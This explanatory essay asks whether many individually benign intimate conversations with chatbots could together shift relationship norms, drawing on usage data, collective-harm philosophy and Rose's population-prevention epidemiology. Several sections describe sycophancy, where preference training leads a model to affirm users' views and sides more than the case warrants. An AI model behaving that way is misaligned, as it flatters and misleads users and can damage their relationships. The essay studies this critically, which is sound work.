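# Aggregate harm from intimate AI conversations that are each benign

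## Intimate conversations with AI and the argument that their effects add up

People talk to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT about their partners, their quarrels, their sex lives and their loneliness. Almost all of these conversations may be harmless individually, but some AI researchers worry about their combined effect. A few models account for an enormous number of these conversations, so a slight bias in their responses, repeated often enough, might change what people expect of one another and how they behave.

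*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a case like the following, with some details added here. Someone's sister cancels a visit at the last minute, and they ask an assistant whether this shows that people can't be trusted. The assistant acknowledges the hurt and offers a plausible reading of what the sister did. A few weeks later the user asks the same thing about a colleague who took credit for shared work, and later about a friend who never called back. Every reply is kind and reasonable, but the assistant keeps confirming the same view of other people and learns which explanations the user accepts. By the tenth conversation, the user finds it hard to take seriously more ordinary explanations, such as that the sister was ill or the friend was busy, even though a reviewer would approve any one of the ten conversations.

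An intimate conversation is an exchange with an AI about the user's close relationships, conflicts, sexuality or feelings. The term covers companionship, romantic role-play and requests for advice. A conversation is individually benign if a careful reviewer who saw only that conversation would find it acceptable. An aggregate harm is one found in the total or pattern of many conversations but not in any single one. A nudge is a small influence on a user's belief, expectation or intention, whether or not it is deliberate.

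In the case of the cancelled visit, a reviewer with the user's whole history could spot the pattern. But if a hundred million people each asked the question once, and each reply leaned very slightly toward distrust, every user's full history would look fine, and only someone comparing averages would find the lean.

### How common these conversations are

The best public figures are for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. The number of people is probably lower. As Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains, the method OpenAI described in 2025 counts logins and, for visitors who don't log in, browser cookies, so a person with two accounts can count twice.

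Intimate conversations seem to make up a small share of ChatGPT use. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations, so that no human read them. They put 1.9% of messages under "relationships and personal reflection" and 0.4% under games and role play. They call these shares fairly small and contrast them with an earlier estimate by Zao-Sanders that therapy and companionship were the most common use. They think that estimate, which drew on hand-collected posts from sites like Reddit and Quora, was unrepresentative, and they are very likely right.

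ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a 1.9% share amounts to roughly 50 million messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. That averages about one such message every two weeks for each of the 700 million weekly users at the time. If the share and users' habits had stayed the same while the user count grew to 1.2 billion, the daily figure would now be around 85 million.

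OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 through December 2025. Neither result proves that conversations about relationships make up a growing share of messages, since "personal" use also includes recipes and homework.

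The 1.9% figure may be low. A request to soften a text to an ex-husband may well be counted under "Writing". The sample also excludes under-18s, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People probably delete or opt out more often when the subject is private. Apps built for AI companionship are separate and not included in the figure.

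*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations collected in a study of 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. This doesn't establish a rise from the 1.9% that Chatterji and colleagues found, because they counted messages rather than conversations, and the newer study recruited only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Only about a fifth of its participants said they had never used AI for social purposes, so a topic can make up a small share of each person's use and still reach most people.

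### Why one model gives millions of people similar advice

A model's default behaviour is how it responds to a kind of request unless told otherwise. Chatterji and colleagues explain where this behaviour comes from. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which is often part of a word). Billions of internal numbers called weights determine these probabilities, and developers usually set the weights in two stages.

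In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer pushes it toward responses that count as good, for instance by giving it examples of ideal answers, or by having a second model grade its answers and adjusting its weights to earn higher grades. The grading model learns to predict human preferences from people who rate answers or choose the better of two. Finally, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every user message.

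Much of what a model tells a person whose sister cancelled a visit depends on what raters liked in other conversations, and people tend to like agreement. No one has to decide what the model should say in that case. Li and colleagues cite research in which training on human preferences could favour answers that matched a user's beliefs over true ones. The result is called sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions more than the case warrants.

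Two users of the same model share its weights and system prompt. Their replies won't be identical, because they word things differently, the model picks words partly by chance, and some assistants remember earlier conversations, but the same tilt in the probabilities affects both users. Suppose a sensible group of friends, hearing about ambiguous behaviour by someone's partner, would call it a warning sign 20% of the time, and a model does so 30% of the time. If 5 million people a day describe such behaviour to the model, it gives 500,000 more warnings a day than the friends would. Nobody can tell which warnings are the extra ones, because the friends might also have given any single one of them.

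Human advisers have biases too, but their biases differ. One friend always takes your side, while another always thinks you are overreacting. A widely used model brings the same bias to many people at once, and across cultures, since OpenAI reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. But a model's bias can change, and it is easier to fix than a bad advice column. ChatGPT has run on a long series of models, and a change to the weights or the system prompt can strengthen, remove or reverse a bias for everyone who uses that version.

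### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument that intimate conversations could do aggregate harm has five premises.

1. Conversations nudge users. Someone who talks over a quarrel with an AI comes away with slightly different beliefs, expectations or intentions.
2. The nudges share a direction. Across users, they push more one way than the other, for example toward seeing oneself as the wronged party.
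3. The nudges persist or accumulate. They outlast the conversation, or new ones arrive faster than old ones fade.
4. The nudges spread into norms. Enough people change that the shared expectations about what people do, or ought to do, change as well.
5. The result is worse than what would have happened otherwise.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Without the fourth, there could still be aggregate harm, but only to users and the people close to them. The fourth extends the harm to people who have never used a chatbot but whose dates, in-laws or colleagues now expect something different. The third need not be as strong as it looks, because a nudge that would have faded by morning still matters if the user sends the break-up text that night. The argument cannot do without the fifth, because a change in a population's habits is not necessarily harmful, and some changes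 (more people leaving violent partners, say) would be very good.

Testing the first premise means measuring small changes. The usual measure is the effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

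By convention researchers call 0.2 a small effect.

The fifth premise requires a counterfactual, which here means what a person would have done without the AI. Perhaps they would have called a friend, posted on a forum, or lain awake. No one can observe this for a single person, since the same person can't both have the conversation and not have it. Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning people to groups, so that one group shows on average what would have happened to the other.

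The study by Zhao and colleagues illustrates both ideas. They blocked about half of their 625 participants from more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations further in the two-week group, which is half the size of a "small" effect. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile, a change their friends would not notice. The result is also weak evidence about intimate conversation, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and some described asking friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The experiment found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

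### How its proponents put it

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, which happens because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They most want to prevent testers from sampling a system's replies, finding nothing unacceptable, and concluding that the system is safe for years of daily use. The sample can't support that conclusion, just as checking each post in a social media feed can't reveal whether the feed as a whole shows someone only one side of things.

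They give several reasons why such harm is hard to see. A dangerous answer leaves a record that anyone can copy and inspect, but a person who becomes less willing to consider other views leaves no comparable record. Cause is also hard to assign. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Averages can hide a subgroup that is doing badly, but searching through subgroups can turn up patterns that aren't real.

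Li and colleagues also suspect that chatbots could exert tighter influence of this kind than social media does. A feed mostly selects and ranks existing posts, while a chatbot writes its reply to answer the objection the user has just raised. The chatbot may also carry what it learned into the next session, and may help the user with work and shopping too. They present this as a hypothesis about design and have no measurements comparing chatbots with social media.

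The whole paper is similarly cautious. It calls the case of the user who asks whether others can be trusted "an illustrative risk scenario", and it uses the comparison with social media to list mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that repeated use does harm. It points out that advice is supposed to change people, and that someone who becomes more confident or less lonely after months of conversation may simply have been helped. Anyone alleging harm has to name the bad outcome and show that AI use makes it more likely. The paper makes a good case for investigating, but citing it as evidence for any of the five premises would be a misreading.

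*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) starts from how developers train models. Its authors work at Google Research and Google DeepMind, so this is partly criticism from inside the industry. "Alignment" is the work of making a model behave as people want, and the paper calls it "alignment myopia" when that work focuses narrowly on what users prefer in the moment. A rater can tell whether a reply was comforting, but not whether the person who received it has made up with their sister six months later. Training on these ratings therefore rewards comforting replies, even if they make reconciliation less likely.

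Denton and colleagues then extend the argument from individuals to society. Someone who gets used to endless affirmation that demands nothing in return has less practice at disagreement and compromise, and may come to find human relationships too much effort. They cite experiments in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict. They suggest that if enough users come to prefer one-sided company, norms of reciprocity could weaken for everybody. This is close to the full five-premise argument, since it includes the first four premises in some form.

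The later steps of the argument have weaker support. Denton and colleagues cite experiments for the effects on individuals, but for the weakening of reciprocity they cite two papers. One reports associations between the roles that AI companions play and behavioural addiction, and the other's title refers to "the need for research on potential downstream harms".

They also concede much on the fifth premise. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one, and the benefits may be greatest for anxious people and those who face stigma if they seek treatment. They don't regard training as the only cause of the risks they list. They also don't want developers to replace users' preferences with a single fixed idea of what is good for people, since standards of well-being differ between cultures and overriding what users want is paternalistic. They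 ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising and over what period. A company that answered would have to say, for instance, whether it counts the interests of the sister, who never used the product.

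## How acts that harm no one can together do harm

Benign conversations can do harm in aggregate only if acts can together cause a harm that none of them causes alone. This can happen in at least three ways.

Small losses can add up. Suppose an assistant takes the user's side slightly too often after quarrels, so couples make up ten minutes later than they otherwise would. Nobody would complain about ten minutes, but if six million people took that advice each day, together they would spend an extra million hours not speaking to their partners.

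A small shift can push a few people past a threshold. If an AI suggests that a partner's long silences may be worth thinking about, most users will think about them and do nothing more, but someone who had almost decided to leave may leave. If leaving was a mistake, the whole harm falls on these few users and the partners they left, while the average user loses nothing. The number of people harmed depends on how many users were already close to leaving.

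Acts that harm no individual can also weaken a shared practice. An apology works partly because the sender has to put in some thought and give up some pride. If assistants started drafting good apologies for everyone, each sender would be glad of the help, and each recipient would get a better message. After a few years, though, a well-worded apology would no longer show that the sender was sorry. People would have lost a way of showing remorse, and checking individual messages would not reveal the loss, because each one was an improvement.

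### Bandits and torturers

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published an essay on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (also published in Polish; Glover, 2003). In its best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have moral qualms. They see that each plate holds a hundred beans, and that losing one bean makes no noticeable difference. So each bandit "takes one bean from each plate" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). The villagers go just as hungry as the week before, but every bandit can claim that no villager noticed what he took.

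Glover's answer is a "principle of divisibility". Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act did a hundredth of the harm. His example is someone who keeps a heater on during a power shortage and prolongs everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second. He doesn't apply the principle to elections, where there is a sharp line between winning and losing and a surplus vote changes nothing.

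He also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell. Apologies could spiral in the same way if people came to value them less and so put less effort into them.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) replaced the bandits with torturers. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

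Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to, and gives two possible explanations. The first is that pain may get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and the total is as much as he once inflicted on one. The second is that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none itself. To compare these, Parfit imagines that only one torturer presses the button, once, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Under the first explanation, he acts just as wrongly as he would if the other torturers had also taken part. Parfit is inclined to accept that, but he knows many people who don't, so he prefers to appeal to what the group does together.

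Intimate advice only partly matches these stories. Someone who brings every disappointment to the same assistant for years, and gets a slightly distrustful reading each time, is in much the same position as a victim in the Bad Old Days. But when a hundred million people each ask one question, each loses very little, like someone who loses one bean from their lunch. Whether that is serious depends on whether trivial losses to different people add up to a serious harm.

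Parfit thinks that tiny harms to many people can add up to a serious harm. In one of his examples, a commuter drives instead of taking the bus, saving some time but delaying a thousand other people by two seconds each. Other philosophers doubt that any number of two-second delays or mild headaches could matter as much as one ruined life. On their view, even a million hours of couples not speaking is a small problem. The case for worrying about AI advice is therefore stronger where it rests on losses that everyone would consider serious, such as a good marriage ending by mistake, than where it relies on adding up tiny ones.

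### Must some single act make the difference?

Consequentialism is the view that the results of an act determine whether it is wrong. If a thousand acts can together do terrible harm while each makes no difference, consequentialists cannot condemn any of them. Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism in *Do I Make a Difference?* by arguing that this misdescribes the cases, because in every such case some of the acts do make a difference.

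His main example is buying a chicken. A butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever about 25 have sold, so most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of bringing about an order for 25 more birds:

$$\frac{1}{25} \times 25 \text{ chickens} = 1 \text{ chicken}$$

On average, then, buying a chicken causes one more chicken to suffer, just as if the butcher phoned the farm after every sale. But the actual effect of a purchase depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher would still have ordered two crates if any one of them had not bought one. If exactly 50 people do, he would not have ordered the second crate if any one of them had not bought one.

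Kagan's reasoning also applies to advice that pushes people past a threshold. Suppose one reply in ten thousand tips somebody into ending a relationship they would have been glad to keep. A reviewer sees a kind, sensible reply and approves it. The reply is benign when judged individually, but its expected harm is still one ten-thousandth of a lost relationship.

Torture is a harder case for Kagan, because no single switch seems to have even a chance of mattering. He doesn't want to rely on unnoticeable pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels. Instead, he gives a short proof about a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, who says he is not in pain when every switch is off and says he is when every switch is on. If he felt exactly the same after each switch was turned on, he would have to keep giving the same answer, and would still deny being in pain at the end. So at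 least one switch must change how he feels, though the change may be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

Julia Nefsky objected to this proof in "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm" (2011). *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, quotes her central example. Someone raises the voltage a nanovolt at a time on a machine that registers charge only in whole kilovolts. Near one kilovolt the reading could change at any moment, and some mechanical or environmental fluctuation probably determines when it does, so we can't conclude that the machine would have stayed at zero without the last nanovolt. A torture victim may be like this machine, in which case a change in his answer at switch 400 doesn't prove that switch 400 hurt him.

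Chappell replies that Nefsky has shown only that the latest nanovolt need not be the one that changed the reading. Given the fluctuations that actually occurred, there was some minimum voltage at which the reading would have changed, so one nanovolt, perhaps an earlier one, did change it. Nefsky also suggests that there may be no exact point at which overfishing ruins a fish population. Chappell answers that each missing fish makes recovery slightly harder, and that only the word "healthy" is vague.

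A commenter on the post raises Nefsky's example about fairness, which Chappell finds more compelling than the fish. Two people have equal claims to millions of gallons of water, and one gets an extra drop. That hardly seems unfair, which suggests that only rough equality matters, and "rough" has no exact boundary. Much of what people care about in close relationships has no exact boundary either. One extra evening of washing up doesn't make a couple's arrangement unfair, but five years of it does.

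Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, holds that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. That seems right, since the kilovolt machine shows that we often can't tell which increment mattered, even if one did. In the dissertation *The Morality of Collective Harm*, Nefsky offers a solution that drops an assumption Kagan shares with his opponents. Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

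### One developer, one default

Judging a developer doesn't require settling any of this. The puzzle about the bandits, torturers and shoppers is how to judge one person's tiny part in what many people do. A developer that sets a default behaviour makes a single choice for everyone who uses the model. In the earlier example of the model that warns users more often than sensible friends would, that one choice accounts for all half a million extra warnings a day. Comparing how people fare under different versions of the model is enough to judge the choice, without finding the conversation that did the harm.

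*Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2019) recounts an ethics student's reasonable worry about Glover's principle. Everyone in Los Angeles contributes to the smog, but each person's share is so small that counting it as more than zero hardly shows they did anything wrong. The developer of a popular model can't use this defense, because its share is large. Parfit's remarks about small chances fit its position better. He writes that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if reactor designers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of disaster from each component, there would soon be a disaster, because there are many components and many days.

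One of the developer's remaining excuses is ignorance. Under Parfit's rule about groups, people act wrongly when they know what harm their acts will do together, and a bias that training produced by accident may surprise the company as much as anyone. This excuse gets weaker with time, because no one is better placed than the company to compare replies across all of a model's users, and it has little defence if it chose not to look.

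Another excuse is that users who want flattery will switch to a competitor. Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise do it. Glover grants that this may be true, but argues that a principled refusal can influence what other scientists find acceptable. An obscure scientist's refusal may achieve little, he says, whereas Bertrand Russell's could have mattered a great deal. The largest AI companies are more like Russell, so their refusal to flatter users could influence other companies.

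If companies' models all lean the same way and any one of them would have been enough to change a norm, each company may also say that its own model made no difference. Parfit describes a similar case in which two people shoot the same victim, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but they killed the victim together and both acted wrongly.

Anthropic and OpenAI both address scale in their guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists scale among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Claude talks with so many people that it has an unusual kind of influence. Anthropic adds that all copies of a model generation share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone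 who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic mainly intends this exercise for requests that could be dangerous, but it works just as well for a question about a cancelled visit.

In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI prohibits using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. It also tells the models not to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, and says selective emphasis can be a form of steering. These rules fit deliberate influence better than a slight, unintended bias. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy comes closer to covering unintended bias, but a model can only follow it one reply at a time. None of these rules limits how biased a model's replies may be across all its users.

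### When a change in norms is a harm

Calling a change in norms harmful requires a standard, and people disagree about which changes are bad. Three hypothetical effects of AI advice are useful for testing standards: more people leave unhappy marriages, apologies become less common, and couples talk more explicitly about consent to sex.

One standard is welfare, by which a change is harmful if it makes people's lives worse. By this standard, whether divorces are harmful depends on which marriages end. Leaving a violent husband is usually a great gain, while leaving in the worst month of a marriage that would have recovered is a loss, and a national divorce rate doesn't distinguish the two. The welfare of children and of the spouse who wanted to stay also counts. Fewer apologies would be good for people who apologise for everything but bad for those who are owed an apology and never get one.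 More explicit talk about consent might make some evenings more awkward, but that is a minor harm if it prevents unwanted sex.

Welfare is the right thing to care about here, but it is hard to measure, and people disagree about what it is. A devout couple may think their marriage is worth keeping even though they know it makes them unhappy.

A second standard is autonomy, meaning that people changed through their own reasoning, with a fair view of the facts. A woman who leaves her partner after an assistant helped her think about money, the children and what she wants has made her own decision. If the assistant had only repeated her complaints in better prose, the decision would be less her own, so it could fail this standard even if leaving was wise. Autonomy is also a reason to favour explicit talk about consent, which gives both partners a better chance to say no.

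The weakness of the autonomy standard is that it tends to be applied to one person at a time. A nudge that slightly changes the odds leaves each user free to ignore it, so someone checking for violations of autonomy may find none in a hundred million conversations, even if those conversations together do harm. The standard also barely covers people who never used an assistant but now live with a norm they didn't choose, such as a man whose friends have stopped apologising.

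The third standard is the later judgment of the people affected. Researchers could ask users a year after they left a partner whether they are glad they did. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar test to dependence on Claude, where it matters whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. This standard is attractive because it doesn't require a company or a philosopher to define a good life, so the devout couple can answer for themselves.

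But the change may also affect how people judge it. People who have left a marriage have reasons to believe they were right. Someone who has stopped apologising may feel content and no longer notice when an apology is due. Asking the other people involved would help, since a sister who never got an apology can describe what that was like. Even that fails for changes that take a generation, because few people will remember the old norm well enough to compare.

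None of the standards works alone, but they come closer to agreeing on the examples than one might expect. If people make fewer of the apologies they owe, that looks like a harm by all three standards, provided that researchers also ask the people who were owed the apologies. More talk about consent looks like an improvement, unless it becomes a script that people recite without listening. A rise in divorces could be a harm or a liberation, and we can't tell which without knowing who left whom and how they are doing.

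### Whether companies should choose

There is a strong case that AI companies shouldn't be deciding any of this. Nobody elected them to determine how often couples split up. Their users live in societies with very different ideas about marriage, apology and sex, while their staff come from a narrow slice of those societies. They also have a financial interest in users coming back. Accidental bias is worrying at this scale, and deliberate bias is worse. If a company steers all its users toward a mistaken idea of a healthy relationship, fewer people will be living differently, which makes the mistake harder to detect.

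No default response leaves people where they were. When a woman asks whether she should leave a husband who is dull but not unkind, the assistant can suggest that she talk to him, ask what she wants, list the arguments on both sides, or decline to give an opinion. Asking what she wants puts her wishes before his. A balanced list may make leaving seem more normal than she had thought. Declining sends her back to what she already believed, or to a friend who has always hated him. Over millions of such questions, each default would probably lead to a slightly different number of divorces. A company that refuses to think about this will still affect that number without knowing how.

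This reply is right, but people sometimes take it to show more than it does. A company is responsible for the effects of its defaults, but that doesn't entitle it to aim for whatever effects it likes. A developer can make some corrections without a view on how many marriages should end. If a model labels ordinary behaviour a warning sign much more often than the facts support, the developer can fix that because the model is wrong about the evidence. The same goes for a model that is given one side of a quarrel and writes as if it had been given both.

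Other choices inevitably involve contested values, such as how much weight to give a promise that has become a burden. For these, a company can at least publish its default and let users change it. It could also set different defaults in different countries, so that any mistake would affect fewer people. But if a default simply followed local opinion, the AI would in some places tell a woman to stay with a husband who hits her.

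## Why a small shift in everyone can matter more than a large risk to a few

A company that wants to prevent harm from intimate conversations can try to find and protect the users most at risk, or slightly change how its model responds to everyone. Medicine faces the same choice with heart disease. Geoffrey Rose, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, made the best-known case for the second approach in "Sick Individuals and Sick Populations" (1985).

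### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose encouraged his medical students to ask, "Why did this patient get this disease at this time?" He thought this was an excellent place to start, but it only addresses how sick people differ from the healthy people around them. A separate question is why a disease is common in one population and rare in another. Rose called the answers to the first question the causes of cases, and those to the second the causes of incidence (the rate at which new cases appear).

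One of his examples is high blood pressure, which was common among middle-aged civil servants in London and absent among Kenyan nomads. Within each group some men had higher pressure than others, probably for mainly genetic reasons. A researcher could learn exactly why one civil servant had higher pressure than another and still not know why the nomads didn't have high blood pressure. The whole distribution was higher in London, and it included many men whose doctors considered their pressure normal, because doctors judge what is normal by what is common locally.

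A cause is hardest to find when everyone is exposed to it. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because the two groups would differ only in susceptibility. He thought something similar had happened with soft drinking water, which may raise the risk of dying from heart disease. Researchers saw no link within Scotland, where all the water is soft, but saw one when they compared towns across the UK.

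People who use the same chatbot are in a similar position to the Scots. Suppose that, by default, it calls a partner's conduct a warning sign slightly too often. An analyst who compared users who broke up with users who stayed together might find that the first group was younger, or unhappier to begin with. The comparison would not show the model's effect, because both groups used the same model.

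Exposure to AI in general varies. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports survey data on 1,163 American adults. Among those without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI for personal purposes, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. This variation helps researchers, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Such differences are less of a problem when comparing versions of a model.

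### Two strategies for prevention

Rose paired his two questions with two strategies. The high-risk strategy is to find and treat the people most likely to fall ill. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk, usually by a little.

The high-risk strategy comes naturally to doctors. The advice fits the patient, doctor and patient both have a reason to take it seriously, and any side effects fall on people who have a lot to gain. In one of Rose's trials, his team screened about 20,000 civil servants, identified some 1,500 smokers with other risk factors, and counselled half of them. The counselling worked very well, he thought, because these men knew they had a special reason to stop smoking.

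But doctors are bad at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease study, the men at highest risk were those with both known risk factors and early signs of disease. Only 22% of them had heart attacks over five years. They made up 2% of the men in the study and had only 12% of the heart attacks.

Rose's clearest example is Down's syndrome. The risk was about 13 in 1,000 births for mothers aged 40 to 44, and 0.7 in 1,000 for mothers under 30. But the younger mothers had 78% of all babies, so half of the babies with Down's syndrome were born to them, and only 13% to mothers aged 40 and over. A small risk can therefore cause more cases than a large one if enough people face it. Using data from a study that has followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, since 1948, Rose also estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30%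 of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it, because most people would have been fine anyway. Rose called this the prevention paradox. For example, someone who wears a seat belt on every journey for fifty years will probably never need it.

Safeguards for users in crisis are the AI version of the high-risk strategy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm, covers what companies can do in their policies, in the model itself and in the product built around it. A typical safeguard detects signs that a user is suicidal and directs them to a helpline. By design, it does nothing for a user who is merely annoyed with their sister.

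The equivalent of the population strategy is to change a model's default behaviour. For example, a model might ask how the other person would describe a quarrel before it takes sides. A few users would find the question irritating. Most wouldn't notice a benefit as small as a quarrel ending ten minutes sooner, so the company would get no credit for it.

This makes the population strategy hard to argue for inside a company. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) describes an "individualising pull" in public health. Money and political attention go to measures that help identifiable people, because their effects are easy to see and to credit. Advice for individual drinkers therefore gets more support than measures that act on the price or availability of alcohol. AI companies probably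 face the same pull, since a suicide is far more visible than a slight rise in distrust.

Rose recognized that mass measures could do harm. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications occurred in only about one person in a thousand each year. When each person gains very little, even a tiny risk can outweigh the gain. Rose therefore distinguished between removing a harmful exposure, such as cigarette smoke, and adding something new, such as a drug. He thought we could presume some safety when removing an exposure but needed evidence to add something.

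The same distinction is useful for AI. Training a model to stop overstating how badly partners behave removes a bias that earlier training put there. Having it recommend couples counselling to everyone who mentions a quarrel adds something new, which could be dangerous for people whose partners are violent.

### The arithmetic of a small shift

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real chatbot. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and that their distrust of their partners follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Anyone more than two standard deviations above the initial mean is distrustful enough to do something harmful, such as secretly searching a partner's phone. At first, 2.28% of users are above that threshold.

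The model then raises everyone's distrust by 0.1 standard deviations. That is about the size of the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. The line is now only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If *Z* is a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations, the share over the line goes from

$$P(Z > 2) = 2.28\% \quad \text{to} \quad P(Z > 1.9) = 2.87\%$$

That is about 600,000 more people, a rise of 26%, even though the typical user has moved only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 54th. The rise is large because the curve is steep there, so many people are just short of the line relative to the number already past it. If the line were at three standard deviations, the same shift would produce a larger proportional rise (38%) but only about 52,000 more people.

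A model could have nearly as large an effect without changing the average. An assistant that agrees with whatever users already believe might make suspicious people more suspicious and trusting people more trusting. If that widened the spread by 5%, about 570,000 more people would cross the line, but anyone who checked only the average would see no change.

| Change in users' distrust | Share more than 2 SD above the original mean | Extra people above that line, per 100 million | Share more than 2 SD below the original mean |
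|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28% | 0 | 2.28% |
| Mean rises by 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 600,000 | 1.79% |
| Spread widens by 5% | 2.84% | 570,000 | 2.84% |
| Both | 3.52% | 1,240,000 | 2.28% |

Imagine that 100,000 of these users are so vulnerable that the model gives each of them a one in ten chance of serious harm. It would seriously harm about 10,000 people, a sixtieth of the number that the 0.1 shift pushes over the line. But one suicide is worse than sixty secretly searched phones, so the problem that affects more people isn't necessarily the worse one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) gives three examples of harms that chatbots might contribute to at scale: a teenager's suicide, a short-term psychosis, and users becoming slightly more isolated from their families. All three deserve attention, but a company can't decide how to divide its effort between them just by counting the people affected.

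Even people who accept Rose's reasoning find it hard to live by. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk about Rose, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway and asked why the police didn't go after boy racers instead. John doubts that this is simple irrationality. He thinks we have good moral reasons both to protect those in most danger and to do as much good as possible overall, and that sometimes we can't do both.

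### How far the analogy holds

Rose could estimate how many deaths would follow from a change in blood pressure because he had long-term data from Framingham. No comparable data exist for estimating how many more phone searches or divorces would follow if distrust rose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nor is there an agreed point at which distrust becomes a disorder, and a person who moves from 1.95 to 2.05 standard deviations above the mean has hardly changed. If harm rises smoothly with distrust, counting the people who cross a line makes a gradual change look sudden. The count makes more sense for acts that people either do or don't do, such as leaving a partner, although the level of distrust that leads to the act will differ from person to person.

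Alcohol is closer to the AI case than blood pressure, because drinking is a behaviour and depends heavily on custom. *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a 2023 review, describes Rose's finding that a population's average alcohol intake correlates closely with its rate of problem drinking. Average intake that was lower by only 15 millilitres of alcohol a week, roughly the amount in one small glass of wine, was associated with substantially less problem drinking.

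This suggests that moderate drinkers influence heavy ones but doesn't prove it, since heavy drinkers also raise the average by themselves. *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve* (Penman and Johnson, 2006) raises a similar problem about body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Rose had compared different countries and inferred that the whole curve would also move together within a single population over time. But the average and the number of extreme cases can also rise together if the upper tail stretches while the lower end hardly moves, which is the pattern Penman and Johnson found in Mississippi between 1990 and 2003. The correlation between average BMI and obesity there was 0.93, as strong as Rose would have expected, but the distribution had become more lopsided.

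Later evidence supports them. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* (Razak and Corsi, 2013) used surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. When the median BMI was one point higher, the 95th percentile was 1.57 points higher and the 5th percentile was only 0.63 points higher. Rose had suspected that weight might be an exception to his rule.

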